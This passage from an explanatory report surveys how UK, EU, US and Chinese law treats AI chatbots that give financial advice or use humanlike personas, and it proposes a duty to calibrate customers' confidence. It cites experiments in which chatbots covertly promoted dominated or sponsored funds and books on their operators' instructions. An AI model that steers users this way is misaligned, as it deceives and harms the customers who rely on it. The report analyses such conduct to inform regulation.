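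On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives licensed firms examples of good and poor practice and draws on the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. The examples introduce no new requirements. Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026) reports that the poor practices Rusu described included tools that exclude vulnerable customers and tools whose makers overstate what they can do.

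The FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said three days later that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had already ruled out AI-specific rules in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months", as BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports.

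The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for AI that can both give advice and take actions. It is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

### Suitability in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between information and personal recommendations. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm to ask about a client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, aims and tolerance for risk before advising her to buy a fund. The firm may then recommend only what is suitable for her. Under the detailed rules, automating the advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

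The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, has guidelines on how robo-advisors should assess suitability. Under these guidelines, robo-advisors should tell clients how much humans are involved and that clients' answers directly affect the recommendation. They should also look for inconsistent answers and check clients' opinions of themselves against objective facts. These checks could help with the oversensitivity to a single answer about risk that Bakshi and colleagues found.

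In a May 2024 statement, ESMA confirmed that firms must act in their clients' best interests when they use AI, and warned about overreliance on it. The statement covers both staff use of tools such as ChatGPT and systems that firms build for clients. In March 2025, ESMA advised the public not to rely on AI tools alone when investing.

Under MiFID II, a robo-advisor must assess suitability, and so must a bank whose assistant makes a personal recommendation. If the assistant only provides information about an investment, the bank's main obligation is to be fair, clear and not misleading. MiFID II has no special exemption for general chatbots. Whether one gives investment advice depends on whether it makes personal recommendations, under the same definition, and whether its provider offers advice professionally.

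MiFID II covers investments such as funds but not every kind of pension. Insurance-based and workplace pensions can fall under other EU laws and national rules. Redress also varies by country. Member states must provide a way to settle complaints about investment firms out of court, but there is no single EU ombudsman.

### Two standards in the United States

American law holds advisers and brokers to different standards. A robo-advisor is normally a registered investment adviser, so it owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It must give advice in the client's best interest (the duty of care) and must not put its own interests first (the duty of loyalty). It must disclose its conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

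Brokers have had to follow Regulation Best Interest since 2020. When a broker recommends an investment or a type of account to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest at that time. It usually has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards.

A bank's assistant isn't making an investment recommendation when it explains a customer's balance. But if it recommends a fund through the bank's brokerage business, Regulation Best Interest applies. Bank of America avoids the issue by ruling out investment advice from its assistant, Erica.

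A broker's tone can affect whether a message counts as a recommendation. Regulators consider whether the message could reasonably seem like a call to action and how closely the broker has tailored it to the customer. "Many people use funds like this" is less likely to count than "This is a great fit for you, so let's get you started".

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker must supervise its chatbot, and what the chatbot tells customers must be fair and balanced. A chatbot that left out a company's drawbacks, as Takayanagi and colleagues' extroverted advisor did, could easily break the rule on balance. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 added warnings about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond what the user intended.

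A general chatbot's provider would owe a fiduciary duty only if it counted as an investment adviser, which broadly means someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. The law excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. A chatbot that reads a subscriber's accounts and gives her individual answers is much less like those newsletters.

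American customers have no equivalent of Britain's ombudsman. They can take a broker to FINRA arbitration, and they may take an adviser to court or arbitration, depending on the contract. A chatbot user would have to rely on general consumer or contract law. Advice about a workplace retirement plan may also fall under ERISA, the federal pension law, which has its own fiduciary rules.

### The rule that the SEC withdrew

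In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, proposed a rule on predictive data analytics. It would have covered brokers and advisers that used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

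The experiments by Greubel, Salvi and their colleagues support that last requirement, since disclosure had no clear effect on how much their chatbots swayed people. A rule on what a firm may instruct its chatbot to do doesn't depend on customers noticing a disclosure and knowing how to respond to it.

Critics objected that the proposal was too broad and could cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, and that existing duties already dealt with conflicts of interest. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, and said any future rule would need a new proposal.

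The withdrawal left a gap in how broker rules apply to chatbots. Regulation Best Interest requires brokerage firms to reduce conflicts of interest that give individual employees a reason to favour the firm or themselves. A chatbot earns no commission, so this requirement doesn't fit a case where the firm instructs it to promote an expensive fund. The firm must still disclose the conflict and may not put its own interests ahead of the customer's, so recommending a fund that is clearly worse than an alternative in some respects and better in none would still be hard to defend.

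The proposal would not have closed the gap for general chatbots, because it applied only to registered brokers and advisers.

### Should general chatbots come inside the perimeter?

The argument for extending the rules to more chatbots starts with the customer. If a regulated and an unregulated system use the same facts to recommend the same fund, she can suffer the same loss from either, but she has a right to complain to the ombudsman only about the regulated one. If she wrongly believes that she is protected, she may also rely on the chatbot too much.

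Licensed firms object that chatbots can compete with them unfairly. A bank that offers targeted support must design its recommendation for a group, while a general chatbot can tailor its answer to one person without the same obligations. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers, wants any changes to maintain "a level playing field", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The imbalance is real, although PIMFA's members would benefit from tighter rules for their new competitors.

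Changes in how chatbots make money could strengthen the case. The FCA's Mills Review warns about referral fees and paid placement, which would give providers a reason to favour particular products. The experiment with sponsored books showed how strongly a chatbot can promote what its operator is paid to sell.

The main argument against applying the rules to chatbots is that people might lose cheap help. If every answer about money required a full suitability assessment, providers might make their chatbots refuse such questions. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, people who followed GPT-5.2's advice invested and saved far more than people usually do.

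Whether that would leave people worse off depends on how good the unlicensed advice is. At the earlier stakes, where right advice gains £100 and wrong advice loses £300, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would gain 1,000 people £20,000 in total if each followed one answer. If licensing raised its accuracy to 90%, each answer would be worth £60 on average instead of £20, so the total would rise only if at least 334 people kept using it. If the chatbot had been right only 76% of the time before licensing, 67 people would be enough. Below 75%, the group would be better off without the chatbot. The calculation assumes that people who lose access do nothing, though some might turn to a worse source, such as an influencer.

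A licence also doesn't guarantee good advice. The human advisors whom Mullainathan and colleagues audited were already regulated, and many still pushed expensive funds. Those with a fiduciary duty did better, which suggests that the kind of duty matters as well as the licence. On the related question of access, Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk told International Adviser that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" won't close the advice gap unless it understands the client.

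Regulators have options between full licensing and none. Disclaimers are the cheapest, but those that merely repeat that AI makes mistakes probably won't help much. A notice that users can't go to the ombudsman is more likely to change what people do, because many don't know this. Mills also suggests that the FCA could later let licensed firms use AI to give more individual support, and proposes a public-interest AI service to help people manage money. Both would give people an alternative to unlicensed advice while leaving that advice available.

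The Designated Activities Regime could set rules for only the riskiest activities. For example, the government could ban paid placement in pension recommendations and require a way to complain, while leaving chatbots free to explain what a pension is or help someone plan a weekly budget.

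## Do any rules govern a chatbot's humanlike manner?

Licensing rules mainly concern what an advisor recommends, while a chatbot's manner falls under laws on AI, online selling and unfair business practices. None of the main laws bans a friendly persona, but several ban deceiving or manipulating customers. Those bans differ in how much harm a regulator has to prove and which firms they cover.

The EU has the most detailed rules, and several are very new.

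| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulative techniques | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: duty to disclose that a system is AI | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Delayed until December 2027 |
| Directive 2023/2673: financial contracts made at a distance | In force since June 2026 |
| Directive 2023/2225: consumer credit | In force since November 2026 |
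| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 |

The delay comes from Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. An ordinary chatbot that gives investment advice isn't on the high-risk list, so the delay hardly affects it.

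### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, which could include serious debt. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

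If a bank copied the experiment by Greubel and colleagues and told a friendly chatbot to promote a dominated fund and hide the instruction, the deception would be clear. A randomised comparison could show that it changed many customers' choices. Harm would be harder to establish, because investors in the experiment lost only about 6 pence each. A regulator would have a much better case if the chatbot had cost thousands of pension savers £1,000 each.

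A chatbot that is cheerful but honest about its funds probably uses no banned technique. According to the act's recitals, which explain its aims, lawful advertising and other common commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) argues that the EU did not design these bans for relationships between people and chatbots. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September, addresses such relationships directly. It would stop providers from simulating friendship in ways likely to create emotional dependence, and it covers general chatbots as well as companion apps. But it is meant to protect minors, who rarely make major financial decisions such as how to invest a pension.

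### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design their chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the July amendments did not postpone this duty. The amendments did give some providers more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market in August had until 2 December. These marks help software recognise such content, so they do little to change a customer's impression of the chatbot.

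A bank can comply with a disclosure rule by opening with "You're chatting with our AI assistant" and still keep the assistant's name, jokes and sympathy. The notice matters most when people would otherwise mistake the machine for a person, as they did in Luo's sales calls. Users of a banking app mostly know already that they are talking to a machine, and Nass's experiments suggest that a friendly manner may influence people just as much when they know.

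Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This will protect borrowers indirectly by making loan officers more careful with credit scores, but it doesn't require a firm to prevent the same bias in customers who use its chatbot.

### The right to ask for a human

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts* (2023), usually cited as Directive 2023/2673, gives further rights to people who buy a financial service online or by phone. Before a customer signs, the firm must explain the product well enough for her to judge whether it fits her needs and finances. If the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice, she can ask for a human, free of charge and during business hours.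 After signing, she can do so only in justified cases. In a dispute about the explanations, the firm must prove that it complied.

Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* describes the Irish version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot. The directive's text is narrower, because where another EU law has rules on explaining a particular product, only those rules apply. The recitals give the laws on investments, mortgages and insurance as examples. This directive therefore lets a customer insist on a human when a chatbot offers her a savings account, but not when it recommends a fund, even though she could lose much more on the fund.

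The right to withdraw has a similar gap. Customers generally have 14 days to cancel, or 30 for a personal pension, which gives them time to reconsider without the chatbot's encouragement. But the right doesn't cover products whose price moves with the financial markets, such as units in a fund.

Borrowers have a separate right under Directive 2023/2225, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay, the borrower can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear their side and review the decision. Hogan Lovells compare this with chatbot users' right to human help. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives a right to human review, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing.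 The credit directive applies even if a loan officer uses the software but makes the final decision.

Borrowers ask for a review only if they suspect a mistake. In the FCA's experiment on credit refusals, detailed explanations made people worse at spotting some kinds of mistakes.

### Manipulative interfaces

Directive 2023/2673 also has a rule on interfaces, with no exception for investments. Member states must stop firms from designing or running an online interface that manipulates customers or otherwise materially impairs "their ability to make free and informed decisions". According to the recitals, this can happen "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm, which should make the rule easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban.

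The directive names three practices: giving some choices more prominence, asking again after the customer has decided, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. National laws must address at least one of them. A chatbot can do things in conversation that are similar to a website's large buttons and repeated pop-ups. Salvi's chatbots described sponsored books with enthusiasm and other books flatly, which could count as giving some choices more prominence. A chatbot asks again when it replies to a refusal with "Are you sure? I'd hate you to miss out."

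It is less clear whether a kind tone could break the rule if the chatbot presented every option fairly. The rule covers only firms that conclude financial contracts with consumers at a distance, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot that recommends a pension fund but doesn't sell one.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, could close that gap. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the regulation would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, including the provider of a general chatbot. It would also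 absorb the separate rule on financial interfaces, although member states could still set stricter rules for financial services.

The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU. The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

Two of its clarifications are particularly relevant to a warm persona. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that circumstances could make someone vulnerable, not just age or disability. That could include a customer who has just lost her husband or her job. Continuing to use a service would also count as a commercial decision, so a persona that manipulated a subscriber into staying could break the rules even if she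 bought nothing else.

The proposal lists ten manipulative designs that would always be illegal. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, one is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A chatbot might do this by telling a customer who declines a pension plan that she is letting her future self down. A leaked draft went further and included specific provisions for chatbots that simulate relationships, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that users could have switched such features off.

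### Can a persona be deceptive under American law?

American regulators would have to rely mainly on general consumer law. The FTC can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It considers the overall impression as well as the literal words, so a persona can make an implied claim. For example, "I've studied thousands of portfolios like yours" implies expertise and "I'm only here for you" implies loyalty, while "Happy to help!" implies neither. The claim of loyalty would be misleading if the firm had told the chatbot to promote its most expensive fund.

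The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This rule is hard to apply to a warm persona. If the fees were one click away, the firm could argue that customers could have avoided the loss by checking them.

The federal ban on abusive practices in consumer finance could apply to a warm persona. One way a firm can break it is by taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests. Suppose a bank's assistant spends months telling a customer that it is looking out for her, then steers her into an overpriced loan. Even if everything it told her about the loan was true, the bank might still have abused the reliance that the persona created. The ban covers some financial advice as well as loans and accounts, so it could arguably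 apply to a general chatbot's finance features. It does not cover brokers and advisers acting under SEC regulation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used this argument against Navient, a student loan company. It alleged that Navient encouraged struggling borrowers to call for help finding the right repayment option, then steered many into costly pauses in repayment. Navient settled in 2024 for $120 million without admitting wrongdoing. Navient's advisers were human, but a firm could make the same offer through a chatbot. The CFPB cut back its enforcement sharply in 2025, but state attorneys general can also enforce the ban.

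The best-known AI cases have concerned explicit claims. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said tests had found 53% accuracy on general content. In finance, the SEC fined Global Predictions $175,000 in 2024 over claims including that it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Cleo's settlement concerned promises about cash advances and fees, not its joking persona. These cases show that firms need evidence for what they say about an AI's ability, but regulators did not treat a friendly tone as a claim in itself in any of them.

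### Do the rules on companion chatbots cover finance?

China regulates humanlike manner more directly. Its measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures target emotional interaction, so they are unlikely to affect an assistant that only checks balances. They are more likely to cover a money coach designed as a long-term companion.

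California's law on companion chatbots covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but it exempts those used only for customer service. New York's law has a similar exemption, so most bank assistants fall outside both. A general chatbot could meet California's definition, and its provider would then have to tell users that it is an AI if they might reasonably mistake it for a person. Neither law sets a standard for financial advice.

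### A duty not to inspire too much confidence

A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and never lie to or pressure people, yet still leave them too confident in its answers. A calibration duty would address this directly by prohibiting a firm from making people more confident in its system than the system's measured accuracy supports. None of the laws described above contains such a duty, but they provide most of what is needed to create one.

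American advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Directive 2023/2673 makes firms prove that they explained a product properly, and under Britain's Consumer Duty firms are already expected to support informed decisions. The new step would be to treat the confidence a persona creates as a claim about accuracy and to require evidence for it.

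Take an invented chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The firm shows its answers to a sample of customers and asks how likely each answer is to be right. If *a* is the measured accuracy and *c* is the customers' average estimate, the duty could require that

*c* − *a* ≤ 5 percentage points.

Suppose customers' estimates average 72% with a plain version and 82% with a friendly one. The plain version passes with a gap of 2 points, but the friendly one fails with a gap of 12.

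Those extra 10 points could change what customers do. At the stakes used earlier, where right advice gains £100 and wrong advice loses £300, someone who believes the 82% figure expects to gain

(0.82 × £100) − (0.18 × £300) = £28

from following an answer. In fact she will lose £20 on average. Someone who believes the figure is 72% expects to lose £12, so she ignores the advice and loses nothing.

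If wrong advice cost a customer only £100, both customers would follow the chatbot's advice and gain £40 on average, so overconfidence would do no harm. A regulator could therefore concentrate on cases where the break-even accuracy lies between the chatbot's real accuracy and the accuracy customers believe it has.

The firm should run the test separately for each subject. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time about budgeting and 50% about pensions, customers who think it is right 82% of the time about both trust it slightly too little on budgeting and far too much on pensions. The firm could then correct the pension answers, make the chatbot sound less certain about them, or send pension questions to a human.

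Asking customers about their confidence would miss those who follow a warm chatbot's advice out of politeness or because they feel calmer about the risk, so the firm would also need to compare how often customers follow wrong advice from each version.

### Could anyone prove that the tone caused a loss?

Individual customers would rarely be able to. If the effect that Yazan and colleagues estimated applied to financial advice, a warm tone could raise the share of people who follow a wrong answer from 40% to 58%. Of every 58 people who followed it, 40 would have done so anyway, if warmth put nobody off. The chance that the tone caused any one person's loss would be

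(58 − 40)/58 ≈ 31%.

Civil courts usually require proof that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the loss, so every customer's claim would fail, even though the chatbot's tone would have caused almost a third of the losses.

A regulator could avoid this problem by looking at all the customers together. Suppose a friendly chatbot gives 1,000 people the wrong answer, and the 580 who follow it lose £300 each. If the friendly manner caused 180 of those losses, the regulator could order the firm to divide £54,000 among all 580 people, about £93 each. The regulator would need a randomised test of the firm's own chatbot to estimate the extra losses, because existing experiments disagree about the effect of tone.

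### Can a firm measure accuracy well enough?

A regulator can measure a chatbot's accuracy on questions with clear answers. Testing a chatbot that is right 70% of the time on 1,000 questions about fees, tax rules or contribution limits would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the margin would be about 9 points, too wide to enforce a 5-point limit. The questions should come from ordinary customers, since Choukhmane and colleagues found that expert prompts improved a model's advice. A regulator could also keep its own questions secret so firms couldn't train their chatbots on them.

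Many important questions have no agreed answer, such as how much of her savings a retiree should withdraw each year. The duty could cover only questions with checkable answers, such as whether another product is better in some way and worse in none. For other questions, it might forbid a chatbot from sounding certain where qualified people disagree, but that rule would govern content and be harder to enforce.

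Firms could also avoid the duty by not testing their chatbots if it applied only to those that had measured accuracy. The duty would have to treat an untested chatbot's claims as unsupported, much as the FTC treated DoNotPay's. It also wouldn't guarantee good advice, because a chatbot that was right half the time would comply if customers knew how unreliable it was. Suitability rules would still have to protect customers from bad recommendations.

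### Would the duty restrict design too much?

A ban on names, jokes or sympathy would be crude, because a cue that misleads customers in one product may be harmless in another. The calibration duty would limit how much a persona misleads customers and leave its design to the firm. A bank could keep its persona if tests showed that customers judged the chatbot's accuracy correctly.

Designers could still object that they can't tell in advance which phrases will fail. Tests with more than 1,000 participants are also harder for a start-up to afford than for a large bank. Regulators could require full tests only from firms above a certain size, much as China sets user thresholds for repeat safety assessments, and let smaller firms rely on published results for similar designs.

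In the United States, freedom of speech is a further obstacle. The government can prohibit misleading commercial speech, but a rule that dictated a chatbot's tone would be hard to defend. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that its chatbots' output was speech. A rule based on evidence that customers were misled would probably be easier to defend than one that listed forbidden styles.

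### What about anxious customers?

Some people leave their savings in cash because investing frightens them, and a reassuring chatbot might help them. The calculation of a £20 loss assumed that ignoring the advice cost nothing. If doing nothing costs a customer £50, she is £30 better off following the chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The break-even accuracy falls to

(£300 − £50)/£400 = 62.5%.

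A friendly tone could harm a customer who would have managed well alone but help one who would have done nothing. A strict calibration duty might take that help away, particularly if firms responded by making all their chatbots cold. Embarrassed customers might then stop asking about their debts.

The duty would still allow reassurance that corrects excessive doubt. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time but customers think it is right only 60%, a tone that raises their estimate to 75% makes the estimate more accurate. For the 70% chatbot, the firm could explain what leaving money in cash is likely to cost, which gives the customer a good reason to invest without exaggerating the chatbot's ability.

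The chatbot could also be kind about the customer's feelings without sounding sure of the answer. It could say "Many people find this stressful," which makes no claim about a fund, instead of "You can't go wrong with this one." Shi and colleagues found that a model could follow a similar instruction, to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, without losing accuracy on trivia. They didn't test whether anxious customers would take the sympathy as a reason to trust the recommendation.
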